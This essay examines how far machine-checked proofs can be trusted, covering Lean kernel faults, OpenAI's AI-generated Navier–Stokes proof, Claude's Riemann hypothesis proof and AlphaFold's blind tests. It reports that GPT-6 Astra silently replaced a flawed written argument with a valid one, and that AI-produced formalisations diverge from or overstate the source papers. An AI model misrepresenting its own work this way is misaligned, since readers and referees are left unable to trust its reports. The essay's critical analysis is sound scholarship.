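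A more thorough remedy is to prove that the checker can never accept a false proof. In 2019 Mario Carneiro proved that Lean's underlying theory is consistent, provided that standard set theory remains consistent when some extra axioms about very large infinite sets are added. Kumar's proof didn't contradict this result, because the kernel's code did not match the theory. Carneiro and others have therefore been working on a proof about the code of lean4lean. This work had not exposed the July fault because it had yet to cover nested inductive types, which were among the last parts remaining. In November the Lean and Mathlib communities reported that two checkers for Lean had been proved sound.

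A soundness proof about lean4lean's logic does not cover the software that runs programs written in Lean, so it would not have ruled out the August memory error, which was in that software. People also have to check the soundness proof itself. If they use the official kernel, a fault in the kernel could let a mistake through. Using an unrelated proof assistant would reduce that risk.

The third remedy is to separate the proof from the source code that produced it. Lean can export a proof as a plain file of definitions and logical expressions, with no program in it to run. Other checkers can read this file. *Type Checking in Lean 4*, a guide to writing such a checker, says that "citizen scientists" can do it, but that it will take longer than an afternoon. Comparator compares the theorem in the exported file with a statement that the user trusts.

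That comparison guards against tricks that work even when the kernel has no fault. Rute (2025), in *A better Lean checker*, gives a two-line example that redefines the plus sign as multiplication and then proves "1 + 0 = 0". The kernel correctly accepts the proof, since 1 times 0 is 0, and the proof also passed Lean's other standard checks. The exported file shows the redefinition, and the theorem no longer matches a statement about ordinary addition. By December, Rute was arguing that Lean had no clear notion of correctness for proofs by AI systems or cranks.

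Exporting would have blocked Hulin's fault, which worked only if the metaprogram ran alongside the kernel. It didn't block Kumar's, because the exported file still contained the bad definition. A separately written checker was the right defence against Kumar's fault, provided the user had updated it.

Exported proofs also let people recheck old results after a checker is repaired. According to Lean Kernel Arena's *Checker "official"*, version 4.35.0 of the kernel accepts Mathlib in about 34 minutes, and kiota accepts it in about 37. Mathlib could still depend on a fault that both checkers share, but its theorems don't seem to have depended on any of the faults repaired so far.

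## The Navier–Stokes proof and the mismatch between code and paper

Even a faultless kernel verifies only that a formal proof establishes a formal statement. People who hear that Lean has checked the proof of a famous problem tend to assume that the problem is solved and that the accompanying paper explains how. Both assumptions were disputed in autumn 2026, after OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem.

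The Navier–Stokes equations apply Newton's second law to a fluid:

∂u/∂t + (u·∇)u − νΔu + ∇p = f

Here u is the velocity at each point and time, p is the pressure, ν is the viscosity (how strongly the fluid resists shearing) and f is any external force. The first two terms are the acceleration of a small parcel of fluid. A second equation, ∇·u = 0, means the fluid can't be compressed. The problem is whether a three-dimensional flow that starts smoothly can reach unlimited speed in a finite time, which mathematicians call blow-up. No real fluid can do this, so blow-up would mean the equations had stopped describing the fluid. In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute made this one of its seven Millennium Prize Problems, each worth $1 million.

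### What OpenAI's agents produced

OpenAI announced its solution on 8 September 2026. According to OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), the work began a week earlier, after the company heard rumours that two of the prize problems had been solved. It assigned groups of AI agents, all running on an unreleased model, to every open Millennium problem. Some groups tried to prove that flows always stay smooth, and others tried to prove blow-up. Nearly 100 agents first solved a related problem about fluids without viscosity. OpenAI then moved agents from the other problems to Navier–Stokes, gave them that solution, and passed useful ideas between groups.

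The successful group ran about 10,000 agents at once. It reached a proof on 5 September, 88 hours after the first agents started, by which time its agents had sent 2.7 million messages. A different model, GPT-6 Astra, produced the Lean version in another 17 hours.

The main theorem of OpenAI's *Finite time blowup for Navier–Stokes* is that, for every positive viscosity, some smooth force can drive a fluid from rest to unlimited speed by time 1 while its energy stays bounded. If any force will do, one can simply choose a flow that blows up, substitute it into the left side of the equation and call the result f. Keeping f smooth at the moment of blow-up is hard because the terms on the left must cancel even as they become infinite.

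OpenAI's flow is a vortex that gets thinner and faster. With time τ left before the blow-up, its core has a radius of about τ^(1/2) and a height of about τ^(1/2 − h), where h is a fixed number between 0 and 1/100. Its volume is therefore about τ^(3/2 − h). Its speed is about τ^(−1/2 − h), which grows without limit as τ goes to zero. Energy is proportional to volume times speed squared, or τ^(1/2 − 3h), which shrinks to zero. Around the core, small oscillating pulses carry momentum so as to cancel the part of the force that would otherwise become infinite. The last step is to show that no other smooth solution with bounded energy exists for the same force, because it would have to agree with this one up to the blow-up.

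The Lean code is public. The introduction to its repository, *NavierStokesAndEuler*, directs readers to instructions for checking it with comparator, but names nobody outside OpenAI who has done so. No outsider seems to have published a check like Buzzard's of the Fermat proof, though someone outside OpenAI has probably run the code. Quanta Magazine reported that the Lean check gave mathematicians confidence in the result. The European Mathematical Society was more cautious in its *EMS statement on Navier–Stokes announcement* (2026), published two days after the news, writing that the problem "may finally have been resolved".

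### The official problem and the one experts had in mind

Charles Fefferman's official description of the problem gives four statements, and a proof of any one would settle it. Statement A is that every smooth flow with no external force stays smooth. Statement C is that some starting flow and some smooth force lead to a breakdown. B and D are the corresponding statements for flows that repeat in space. OpenAI proved C and D.

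Most specialists had been thinking about fluids with no external force. Howlett's *Did OpenAI solve the wrong Navier-Stokes problem?* quotes Luis Silvestre of the University of Chicago, who considers the Clay problem settled but the main problem still open. Ten days after the announcement, three mathematicians posted a proof that OpenAI's method can never produce blow-up without a contrived force. A and C could therefore both be true. Diego Córdoba, who helped develop the strategy of constructing a force, defends the official version, arguing that every known fluid is under some external force.

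The mismatch was between the official description of the problem and the question most experts wanted answered. Lean did not cause it, and comparing the code with the official text would not have revealed it. As far as anyone has reported, the formal statement matches C, which has been in the official description since 2000.

### Definitions with unexpected values

A formal statement can also look right but mean something else because one of its terms has an unusual definition. *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) gives an example that amounts to the following. Let n be the smallest natural number (counting from 0) that is not the sum of two natural numbers, and let r be 1/(n + 1). Then (r + 1)² = r² + 2r + 1.

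There is no such n, because every natural number is itself plus 0. But a function in Lean must return a value for every input, and Mathlib's function for the smallest member of a set of natural numbers returns 0 when the set is empty. So in Lean, n is 0 and r is 1, both sides of the equation equal 4, and the kernel accepts the proof. It would also accept a proof that n = 0. Someone who read that theorem in its ordinary sense would wrongly conclude that 0 is not the sum of two natural numbers.

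Bastounis and colleagues extend the example to arbitrary polynomial equations and prove that no program can always determine whether a number like n exists, even if it can look up whether any other program ever stops. They conclude that faithful automatic formalisation is harder than any computational problem. This is less of an obstacle in practice, because human referees can't settle every such case either and a translator doesn't need to. It can write "there is a smallest such n, and the equation holds for it" without knowing whether n exists, and Lean will then reject any proof that doesn't show that n exists.

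Mistaken definitions have made famous open problems trivial. *Millennium Prize Problems in Lean 4* is a public collection of formal statements, whose contributors reported several such mistakes in 2026:

- The Hodge conjecture is about certain geometric shapes. Under the collection's definitions none of those shapes had any points, so the conjecture was true because there was nothing to check. Buzzard contributed the Lean proof of this.
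- The P versus NP problem asks whether computers can quickly solve every problem whose solutions they can quickly check. An encoding mistake put every problem in the quickly checkable class, including problems that no computer can solve at all. It would have followed immediately that the two classes differ.
- For Navier–Stokes, the collection at one time offered "A or B or C or D" as a single target. Anyone can prove that without knowing any fluid dynamics. If A is false, some unforced flow breaks down, and C then holds with a force of zero. Contributors removed this target in June, but it came back in July and they had to remove it again in September.

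The collection may have misled someone. In January 2026, Lean users were discussing an earlier claim to have solved Navier–Stokes in a chat thread. Tomas Skrivan noted there that the claimant said he was using a statement from a repository of Millennium problems, apparently this one. Skrivan remembered the repository as mostly AI-generated and full of issues. In April its contributors closed a loophole in the Navier–Stokes statement that involved an empty domain, but it is unclear whether the claimed proof had used that loophole.

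### Where the code and the paper diverge

Even if a formal statement is correct, the formal proof may differ from the one in the paper. Bastounis and colleagues, a team led by Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge, compared individual estimates in OpenAI's paper with the closest theorems in the Lean code. They told GPT-6 Astra that they suspected a mistranslation in a particular passage and asked it to point out discrepancies, which took about three minutes each time. They also compared the texts by hand and describe two places where the texts differ.

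One mismatch is in an estimate for undoing a derivative. The proof has to recover a function φ on a torus from F, its derivative in a fixed direction. In the paper, bounds on the first m + 4 derivatives of F are enough to bound the first m derivatives of φ. The Lean theorem requires bounds on the first m + 5.

The paper's estimate is correct and can be checked by hand. F is a sum of waves, each with a frequency k, which is a pair of whole numbers. If the first m + 4 derivatives of F are bounded, the wave with frequency k has size at most a constant times (1 + |k|)^(−m−4). Undoing the derivative multiplies this by at most a constant times 1 + |k|, and taking m derivatives multiplies it by about |k|^m. The result is at most a constant times (1 + |k|)^(−3). The number of frequencies of size about r is proportional to r, so adding up all the waves gives roughly the sum of r × r^(−3), which is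 the sum of 1/r² and is finite. The Lean proof uses one more derivative than it needs, which makes its sum converge faster but its theorem weaker than the paper's.

The other difference is in the last step of the proof, where OpenAI shows that two solutions with the same force must agree. The argument takes the difference between the two solutions inside a ball of radius R and bounds the effect of the pressure near the ball's edge. The paper's bound depends on R and the size of the difference, while the bound in Lean also depends on how steeply the difference varies from place to place. The paper's bound relies on a published theorem about an operation called the Riesz transform. The Lean proof uses only a special case of that theorem, which is easy to prove directly, and makes up for this with an extra derivative. Bastounis and colleagues find the two bounds hard to compare, and the paper's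 bound does not follow from the one in Lean.

They do not claim that OpenAI's paper contains an error. They chose the two passages themselves, so readers cannot infer from those passages what proportion of the paper matches the code. The passages do show that Lean has not checked every estimate in the form the paper gives.

Such differences are likely because of how systems produce these translations. A model starts from the written proof, writes Lean code, and revises it until Lean accepts a proof of the final theorem. Nothing in this procedure rewards the model for keeping the original argument. Bastounis and colleagues tested this with the claim that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. They asked GPT-6 Astra to translate into Lean a "proof" based on the factorisation (x − 1)(x + 1)², which is wrong, since at x = 0 it gives −1 and the polynomial gives 1. The model returned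 a valid proof using the correct factorisation, (x − 1)²(x + 1). Someone who knew only that Lean had accepted the translation might have thought the original proof was sound.

According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*, Hansen thinks the Lean code accurately reflects a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, but not the one in the paper. OpenAI replied that its models may have found two distinct proofs. The code and paper seem to differ less than that in the two published examples. In each, the Lean theorem serves much the same purpose as the paper's estimate but achieves it differently, as one would expect if GPT-6 Astra had followed the paper's plan and changed steps that were awkward to formalise.

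If the code and the definitions behind its statement are sound, C and D are established and mathematicians can use them, but they can't cite the Lean proof as a check on the paper. For example, an analyst who wants the four-derivative estimate for a function with only four bounded derivatives has to check the paper's argument herself, because the Lean theorem requires at least five. Bastounis and colleagues go further and write that the formal proof's correctness gives no information about whether the written proof is correct. They are right as a matter of logic, but the claim is too strong as a statement about evidence, because a written proof is more likely to be sound if its conclusion is true and a similar argument has been checked by Lean's kernel.

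The paper is also the only version most people would try to read, and it is hard to follow. NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026) reports that mathematicians believe the 166-page proof is technically correct but have learned very little from it. Javier Gómez-Serrano of Brown University thinks it could help the field after serious rewriting. Whoever rewrites it will have to decide at each mismatch whether to explain the paper's argument or the one Lean checked.

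### How often translations change the meaning

There is no reliable figure for how often automatic formalisation changes the meaning of a statement. The most relevant evidence Bastounis and colleagues give comes from a Meta project. In spring 2026, Meta announced that it had translated 26 mathematics textbooks into Lean, producing about 45,000 verified declarations and 500,000 lines of code.

Lean users who looked at Meta's formalisation were unimpressed. Meta had reported formalising 56% of the target statements in one book, but Jack McCarthy could not find one without a fatal error and put the true figure at 0%. Brian Nugent looked at the algebraic geometry, where Meta had reported about 60%. He found that Meta's system had proved exactly the results already in Mathlib and failed on the rest.

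These are critics' comments on parts of one project, so they can't provide a general error rate, and newer models may do better. But other AI systems did most of the project's checks for faithfulness, and those checks missed errors that people found quickly. The 56% and 0% figures are for the same book, and Lean had accepted the code in both counts.

### Remedies

One precaution is to have someone other than the solver write the formal statement before anyone has a proof. A solver who writes the statement can unintentionally make it easier to prove, and may notice only the mistakes that block a proof. In a July 2025 thread about Olympiad problems, Joseph Myers asked an AI company why it had prepared its own Lean statements instead of having the International Mathematical Olympiad provide them. Rute has argued for agreed "challenge files" for many open problems, each containing the theorem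 without its proof, but has warned that these could be misstated too. The Riemann hypothesis already had a statement in Mathlib. For Navier–Stokes, the collection of Millennium problems now has its own version of C. Deriving that version from OpenAI's theorem would be a useful check on both statements, but the collection still lists the problem as open, which suggests that nobody has submitted such a derivation yet.

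Advance statements could also help with the paper. If other people had formalised its numbered lemmas as written, and OpenAI had required proofs of all of them, the targets would have included the four-derivative estimate, and a five-derivative version would have failed. This would check that each lemma is true, but the reasoning between lemmas could still differ between the code and the paper.

Another remedy is to translate the Lean code back into ordinary language and compare the result with the original. Bastounis and colleagues object that this translation may also be unfaithful, so somebody has to check it. Their objection is strong for a 166-page proof but weaker for a theorem that takes up a paragraph, especially if the translator has not seen the original. For a long proof, it may be better to replace the old paper with a new one written from the Lean code, as Hansen's view of the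 code would suggest. Readers would then at least be studying an argument that a kernel had accepted, although they would still have to trust the new paper's explanation of it.

People can also test definitions by deriving consequences that should clearly hold. If the contributors to the Millennium collection had tried to prove that a familiar shape, such as a projective line, has at least one point, they would have found the problem with their Hodge statement. The collection now asks anyone who changes a statement to add a test showing that it is not trivially provable or refutable. But tests catch only the mistakes that somebody thinks of, and one mistake can hide another. The Hodge statement had a second fault, in a map that the definitions left almost unrestricted, and fixing only the first would have turned a trivially true statement into a false one.

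## The Riemann hypothesis proof in 17 million lines of Lean

Levent Alpöge released his proof of the Riemann hypothesis as code alone. By contrast, Claude followed a published proof when it formalised Fermat's Last Theorem, and OpenAI released its Navier–Stokes code with a 166-page paper. Mathematicians who accepted Alpöge's proof that weekend had no written argument to read, so they relied on the results of programs run on the code.

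The hypothesis is about the zeros of the zeta function. When s is greater than 1, ζ(s) is the sum 1 + 1/2^s + 1/3^s + …, and mathematicians extend the function in a standard way to every complex number s except 1. It is zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on, called the trivial zeros. Bernhard Riemann conjectured in 1859 that all the other zeros have real part 1/2. Computer searches had confirmed this for trillions of them, but there are infinitely many. The zeros determine how far the number of primes below x can differ from a smooth estimate. For x = 10¹², the count is 37,607,912,018, and the estimate is only about 38,000 too high. If the hypothesis is true, the error does not grow much faster than the square root of x.

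### A four-page note and 175,187 files

*A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in 17 Million Lines* (Maier, 2026) describes the release as a four-page note and a Lean archive in 14 parts. The archive held 175,187 files with about 819,000 theorems and lemmas, and almost no comments. HeadTopics' *リーマン予想の証明をClaudeと共同で完成、Leanで検証完了* (2026) gives the exact length as 17,374,215 lines. The main theorem is the Riemann hypothesis. Four other theorems state a generalised version for Dirichlet L-functions, which are related to the zeta function and used to study the primes in sequences such as 3, 7, 11, 15.

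In the note, Alpöge dates the work from 6 October to 16 November and describes the mathematics only in fragments. He traces the argument to Stepanov's method, which proves a similar hypothesis for curves over finite number systems. The method limits how many points a curve can have by constructing a polynomial that vanishes many times at each of them. A polynomial's degree limits how many zeros it can have, counting repeats, so a polynomial of degree 100 in one variable can vanish ten times at no more than ten points.

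Whole numbers have no obvious equivalent of vanishing many times. Alpöge credits Claude with the decisive idea for imitating it, a long chain of theta lifts, which carry highly symmetrical functions from one setting to another. In later accounts, the proof relies heavily on divisibility. A whole number divisible by 1,000 is either zero or at least 1,000 in size, so a whole number that is both highly divisible and small has few possible values.

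Alpöge did not claim to understand all of this. Mint (2026) quotes him as writing that he was presenting a complete argument "before having mastered a massive neighbourhood around its mathematics". IBTimes UK's *What Is the Riemann Hypothesis?* (2026) reports that he named higher-rank automorphic forms, the kind of function that theta lifts act on, as an area where his mastery was limited. He had steered the research towards a promising approach, but he wrote that Claude "far outpaced" him near the end.

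He also said a written version was more than 250,000 pages long and too messy to publish. Three days later he said the number was a joke, so nobody outside Anthropic knows how long or how complete the written version was.

### Is the statement right?

On 12 November, eight days before the release, Kevin Buzzard published four questions to ask when someone claims that Lean has checked a proof. Xataka's *Si la pregunta es cómo podemos saber que una solución matemática* lists them: whether the statement is right, whether the code compiles, whether it proves exactly that statement, and whether it exploits a flaw in Lean. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) answered all four the day after the release. Buzzard did not have this proof when he wrote the questions, so nobody could have chosen them to suit it.

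Alpöge used the statement already in Mathlib, which other people had written. Loeffler and Stoll (2025), in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean*, describe the theory behind it, and their paper had been through peer review more than a year before the proof. In ordinary notation, the statement is that for every complex number s, if

- ζ(s) = 0,
- s is not −2(n + 1) for any n = 0, 1, 2, …, and
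- s ≠ 1,

then the real part of s is 1/2. The second condition removes the trivial zeros. The third is there because Mathlib had to give ζ(1) some value, although the real function has none. Volunteers also read the definitions underneath and agreed that they give the classical hypothesis.

There was a further test that did not depend on reading Mathlib's definition of ζ correctly. Robin's inequality is a claim about σ(n), the sum of the divisors of n:

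σ(n) < e^γ · n · ln ln n for every n above 5,040

Here γ is Euler's constant, about 0.577. The inequality narrowly fails at n = 5,040, where the divisors add up to 19,344 and the right side is about 19,237. It holds at 10,080, where the corresponding figures are 39,312 and about 39,878. Mathematicians had long known that the inequality holds for all n above 5,040 if and only if the Riemann hypothesis is true. Maier reports that volunteers combined Alpöge's theorem with an existing formalisation to derive Robin's inequality in Lean. A mistake in the definition of ζ would also have had to go unnoticed in that derivation. A sceptic who distrusts Mathlib's zeta function can therefore start from a statement about divisors and logarithms and use the published equivalence to reach the hypothesis.

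### Does the code compile?

According to the joint statement, dozens of people compiled the library without errors, and their computers all produced the same export file. Andrew Sutherland of MIT kept a public log of his checks. He compiled all 175,187 files, confirmed that the Mathlib files matched the official ones byte for byte, and then rebuilt everything on a machine with no network connection. ENTER.CO's *Claude ayudó a probar la hipótesis de Riemann* reports that the second build reproduced the 61.5-billion-byte export exactly.

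Matching files show that everyone examined the same proof and that nobody's machine had altered or corrupted it, but like any rerun, they don't show that the proof is valid.

### Does it prove that statement?

Volunteers wrote a short file that contained only Mathlib's statement and imported only Mathlib. They compared this statement with Alpöge's theorem using two separately written tools, comparator and a function of the checker con-leche, and both found an exact match. Sutherland confirmed exact matches for all five theorems. These matches ruled out tricks like redefining the plus sign.

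A theorem can match its target and still depend on an unproved assumption, so Sutherland also checked the axioms. All five theorems depend only on Lean's three standard axioms. One makes equivalent statements equal, one lets a proof pick an object from any nonempty collection, and one lets a proof group related objects and treat each group as a single object. If the code had assumed the hypothesis, or a deep theorem that nobody had formalised, it would have appeared as a fourth axiom. Rute had warned Lean users in December 2025 that every extra axiom makes a proof twice as hard to trust.

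### Does it exploit a flaw in Lean?

Some of Alpöge's code skips the checks that Lean's front end normally makes, as did the false Collatz disproof four months earlier. There are innocent reasons to do this, such as speed, but it leaves the kernel as the only safeguard, and a gap in the kernel could have let an invalid step through. Running other kernels was therefore important.

| Checker | How it differs from Lean's kernel | What it accepted | Reported time |
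|---|---|---|---|
| Lean's official kernel | – | Every file, one at a time | Not reported |
| nanoda | Separate program in Rust | The full export | 27 min 42 s, on 80 threads |
| con-leche | Proved sound, relative to set theory | The full export | 3 min 15 s |
| con-ron | Proved sound, relative to set theory | The full export | Not reported |
| lean4lean | Written in Lean | Every file, five of them after Sutherland raised a limit on computing steps | Not reported |

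ITHome's *黎曼猜想 AI 证明代码暴砍 99.5%* reports that volunteers ran further checkers written in C# and Java, which also accepted the proof, and that compiling the original library took 21 hours on a powerful rented server. Nanoda took less than half an hour because, as in the Flyspeck replay, it did not have to search.

Sutherland's log was still incomplete when the joint statement appeared. Maier reports that on the morning of 22 November, two versions of Lean's kernel, the default one and a stricter "paranoid" one, were still checking the full export. The official comparator run on the main proof, which Buzzard had said he was waiting for, was still in its kernel stage. menow.fr's *Claude face à Riemann* reports that some full replays were still running that afternoon. The joint statement had already listed Lean's official kernel among the checkers of the export, so either someone else had finished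 a run or the listing referred to the file-by-file replay.

Xataka reports that every kernel accepted the proof, but gives no separate result for those long runs. Those runs matter less now because anyone who wants an end-to-end check of the hypothesis can use a much shorter proof of the same five theorems. It was released on 25 November and has passed a complete comparator run.

### What people read and what they left to the programs

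People had read the one-line statement and the definitions behind it. Programmers had reviewed the small checkers, more carefully than usual after the summer's faults. Dozens of people had rerun the build, but nobody had read the argument, checked its steps or re-derived the theorem, so by the ordinary standard nobody had reproduced the result.

Earlier computer proofs had more human support. The referees of the Kepler conjecture proof understood its strategy and thought it sound, and Appel and Haken knew what their program was doing with each configuration. In November 2026 number theorists didn't yet know what Alpöge's strategy was, so they had no opinion on whether it was sound. They still had good reason to believe the theorem, so the arrangement that Duede and Davey recommend worked without any human judgement of the argument.

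Acceptance in the narrow sense already has practical consequences. The random primality test described earlier has an older deterministic version, due to Gary Miller, which tests n by trying every value of a up to 2(ln n)², or about 106,000 for a 100-digit number. If the generalised hypothesis holds for Dirichlet L-functions, no composite number can pass. A number theorist who accepts Alpöge's theorems can now treat a pass as conclusive evidence that n is prime.

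She can't do the same with every result that assumes "the generalised Riemann hypothesis", because people also use that name for hypotheses about broader families of functions. Christopher Hooley showed in 1967 that one such hypothesis would imply that infinitely many primes p have a reciprocal whose decimal expansion repeats only after p − 1 digits, as 1/7 = 0.142857142857… does after six. His argument relies on the hypothesis for functions that Alpöge's theorems don't cover, so his result is still conditional. Reading the formal statement is the only way to know which assumptions one may drop.

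### The doubts

One worry is that a program is checking another program's work. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* responds that the two programs are very different. Claude's output is statistical, while a kernel applies fixed rules literally, and a bug in one kernel is unlikely to occur in another written in a different language. The last point is weakened by the fact that nanoda shared one of the faults Selsam found in Lean's kernel. The two checkers with soundness proofs are a better answer. A false proof could pass them only through an inconsistency in set theory, a mistake in the soundness proof or a fault in the software or hardware that runs them, and it would also have to exploit a fault in every other checker. Sutherland told Scientific American that the chance that "anything is fishy here is approximately zero", and on this evidence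 he seems right.

Nearly all specialists also expected the hypothesis to be true, so a checker accepting a proof of it was much less suspicious than a checker accepting a disproof of the Collatz conjecture would be. But their expectation supports only the hypothesis itself and is no evidence that this code proves it.

Most of the critics did not dispute the theorem. The Algorithmic Bridge's *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything* collects their remarks from other outlets. Andrew Granville of the Université de Montréal called the release "garbled" and thought Alpöge should have prepared an intelligible account before announcing anything. Brian Conrad of Stanford found it "completely outrageous" to release a proof without fully understanding it. Maksym Radziwiłł of New York University objected that mathematics is about why things are true, which the code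 doesn't show.

Conrad's complaint is about an author's duties, and someone can share it while being certain of the result. Radziwiłł's complaint is harder to set aside, because much of the expected value of a proof lay in what it would teach. Hector Pasten, a Chilean mathematician quoted in IBTimes Australia's *Anthropic Mathematician Claims Claude Helped Prove Riemann Hypothesis*, expected that a correct proof, once understood, would complete a partial dictionary between branches of mathematics. Certifying that the proof is correct doesn't complete that dictionary. In reply, one can argue that waiting for an explanation would have kept a proof of the most famous open problem in a company's files for months, when outsiders could check it and help to explain it. Terence Tao expects the proof to take time to digest, but notes that there is at least a human author to consult.

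### Which checks were independent of Anthropic

Alpöge works for Anthropic, which makes the model that found the proof and went public the day before he announced it. He called the timing "horrible" and denied that it was deliberate. Mint, citing AP, reports that he had messaged Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to ask whether he could announce the result, because the company was about to go public. This conflict of interest would have been a serious problem if mathematicians had been relying on Alpöge's word or on Claude's track record.

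None of the main checks required that. People outside Anthropic had written the statement and the kernels. Sutherland works at MIT, the volunteers used their own or donated machines, and the two organisations that endorsed the certification are separate from the company. The Lean FRO does have an interest in people trusting Lean, but certifying a proof in which someone else then found a flaw would have badly damaged that trust, and anyone can download the files and look for one.

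When Claude produced a partial result on the zeta function in August, two Anthropic mathematicians, Alpöge and Ralph Furman, examined its ideas, and a colleague worked with Claude on the Lean version. In November, nobody independent had yet examined the ideas in the full proof, but the November checks were still stronger evidence on whether the theorem is true.

Outsiders cannot check how the proof was discovered. Alpöge did not name the version of Claude he used, and nobody outside the company can repeat the six weeks of work. His account is the only source for how much of the proof was his, how much was Claude's, and how many attempts failed. None of this affects the theorem, but it matters to anyone who wants to treat the proof as evidence of what Claude can do.

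### From 17 million lines to 76,000

Volunteers immediately tried to shorten the proof. A project called rh-trim found that the final argument took up 6.6% of the code, while the rest built the tools it used, including much established theory that Mathlib lacked. Deleting everything the main theorems never used would have removed at most about 8% of the code, and the trimmed version never compiled.

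On 25 November Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic released two far shorter versions made with Claude, a compact one of about 76,000 lines and one of about 300,000 with notes for readers. Sernau says he expanded the definitions until the proof was one long flat chain, looked for simplifications that ran across the old file boundaries, and then repackaged it. Some parts needed new arguments. According to Techno-Science's *Riemann hypothesis* (2026), Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo finished checking the compact version with various software tools on 26 November and found no errors, and Sutherland's checks also went well.

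The compact version compiles in an hour or two on an ordinary 12-core machine, which lets far more people check it. One person could also read it in about 160 days, at a minute a line and eight hours a day. That would be tedious, and many lines of Lean depend on automated steps or on theorems in Mathlib, but twelve referees spent about four years on the proof of the Kepler conjecture. The Riemann proof, which nobody could survey on 20 November, may therefore have become surveyable within five days, at least line by line. No mathematician had read it through when ITHome reported the release.

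Superinteressante's *Por que os matemáticos ainda não conseguem ler a prova de Riemann* argues that shortening a proof requires understanding it. Radziwiłł, for example, said he could reduce a 49-page argument for a weaker form of the hypothesis, from OpenAI's October release, to half a page. Sernau's work is a counterexample, because Claude wrote all the new code and nobody claims to understand the result fully. Lean could check whether the proof still held after each simplification. But another mathematician could presumably learn the idea from Radziwiłł's half page, which is not true of 76,000 lines of Lean. The code also lacks what the article, using Tao's word, calls the "penumbra" of a human proof, such as the author's memory of what failed and sense of which steps matter.

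Rubinstein has come closest to writing a version of the proof that people can follow. With help from Claude and AI systems from two other companies, he began writing an exposition within days, and the version dated 22 November runs to 265 pages. It is incomplete because several intermediate results still lack proofs that a researcher could readily follow. He breaks the main argument into 15 steps, according to Root.cz's *Důkaz Riemannovy hypotézy zkrácen o 99,6 %*, and connects the primes with elliptic curves and theta functions. Two longer expositions, of 1,687 and 1,155 pages, also relied heavily on AI, and by 1 December no person had fully reviewed either.

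No kernel has checked these documents, and like the Navier–Stokes paper, they may differ from the code. Someone has to read them closely, which will take longer than running a checker. Abhishek Saha of Queen Mary University of London expects mathematicians working together to produce a readable version of under 10,000 pages, and perhaps under 1,000, according to HeadTopics' *AIが数学界屈指の難問「リーマン予想」を証明。人間はその解読に苦闘している*.

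Hours after Alpöge's announcement, the Stanford mathematician Ravi Vakil announced a separate 900-page draft proof by Alessandro Maria Masullo, written without AI. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* reports that mathematicians are still working through it. If they confirm the proof, they will have established the hypothesis in the traditional way, but they still won't have checked Claude's argument.

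On 29 November the company Axiom Math announced an extension of the method to the zeta functions of certain number fields. An independent check the next day confirmed that the code compiles, but the code depends on three external theorems that the company added as axioms. Until someone compares those axioms with the published theorems, the extension does not have the same standing as Alpöge's result.

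### The Clay Mathematics Institute's rules

The Riemann hypothesis, like the Navier–Stokes problem, is a Millennium Prize Problem. The Clay Mathematics Institute awards the prize only if a solution has appeared in a qualifying outlet, at least two years have passed since publication, and the mathematical community generally accepts it. According to unwire.hk, the institute's website still listed the problem as unsolved on 22 November, although Martin Bridson, the institute's president, had called the announcement one of "historic significance".

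An archive on the author's own website is unlikely to count as a qualifying outlet, so the two-year wait has probably not begun. If a journal published the proof in 2027, the institute could consider a prize in 2029 at the earliest. A journal would also have to decide what to send its referees. Referees could review the statement and the checks in a few days, but most journals would want an exposition too, and a referee who approved it would be vouching for a text the Lean community never certified.

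The delay is longer than a number theorist needs before she drops an assumption from her theorem, but it is still useful. Kempe's error took eleven years to find. A flaw in a machine-checked proof would probably surface sooner, because people can run the same export through every repaired or newly written checker. Two years of such checks would test the proof much more thoroughly than the first weekend's checks.

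## AlphaFold's predicted protein structures

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a shape, which largely determines what the protein does. AlphaFold, a machine learning system made by Google DeepMind, predicts the shape from the order of the amino acids. Its output is a list of atomic positions, without the steps that let a reader or a proof-checking program check a proof. To find out whether a prediction is right, someone has to determine the protein's structure by experiment, which can take years.

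DeepMind trained AlphaFold on roughly 170,000 protein structures that scientists had determined over about fifty years, according to Engadget's *Google shuts down its Nobel-prize winning AlphaFold project*. To predict a new structure, AlphaFold also compares the protein with similar ones from other organisms. If two amino acids far apart on the chain tend to change together from one species to the next, they probably touch in the folded protein, because a change in only one would spoil the fit. Biologists used this clue before AlphaFold, but nobody wrote the procedure AlphaFold uses to turn many such clues into the positions of the amino acids.

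### Blind tests

Since 1994 researchers have tested prediction methods every two years in a competition called the Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction (CASP). Experimenters who have nearly finished determining a structure offer it as a target. Under CASP's call for targets, they must keep the structure out of papers, preprints, conference materials and public databases until the prediction phase ends. The organisers release the protein's amino acid sequence, and teams submit predicted structures. Independent assessors, who may not compete in the part they judge, then compare the predictions with the experimental structures.

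No system can have seen the answers in training, and developers don't choose the proteins, whereas OpenAI selected its 722 manuscripts itself.

One score assessors use is the global distance test, or GDT. They lay the prediction over the experimental structure and measure how far each residue (each amino acid in the chain) is from its experimental position, in ångströms (Å). An ångström is a ten-billionth of a metre, and a bond between two carbon atoms is about 1.5 Å long. According to *Recent Progress of Protein Tertiary Structure Prediction*, the score is the average of the percentages of residues within 1, 2, 4 and 8 Å. If those are 60%, 85%, 95% and 100%, the GDT score is 85.

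In 2018, entrants in the CASP structure prediction contest correctly predicted the overall folds of most proteins for the first time. At CASP14, in 2020, many of AlphaFold 2's predictions were about as accurate as experimental structures. Predictions of complexes, in which several protein chains bind together, improved greatly in 2022. *Tertiary structure assessment at CASP15* (Simpkin, Mesdaghi and colleagues, 2023) reports that most of the best groups were by then using AlphaFold 2 in some way.

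In 2024 more than 100 groups submitted over 120,000 models for CASP16, and CASP (2026) describes the results as suggesting that progress had reached a plateau. For single domains, the compact units that proteins consist of, little was left to improve, and *CASP16 protein monomer structure prediction assessment* reports that no fold was missed. Protein complexes were much harder to predict. According to *Assessment of Protein Complex Predictions in CASP16*, more than 30% of the complexes were highly challenging, and each group got only about a quarter of these right.

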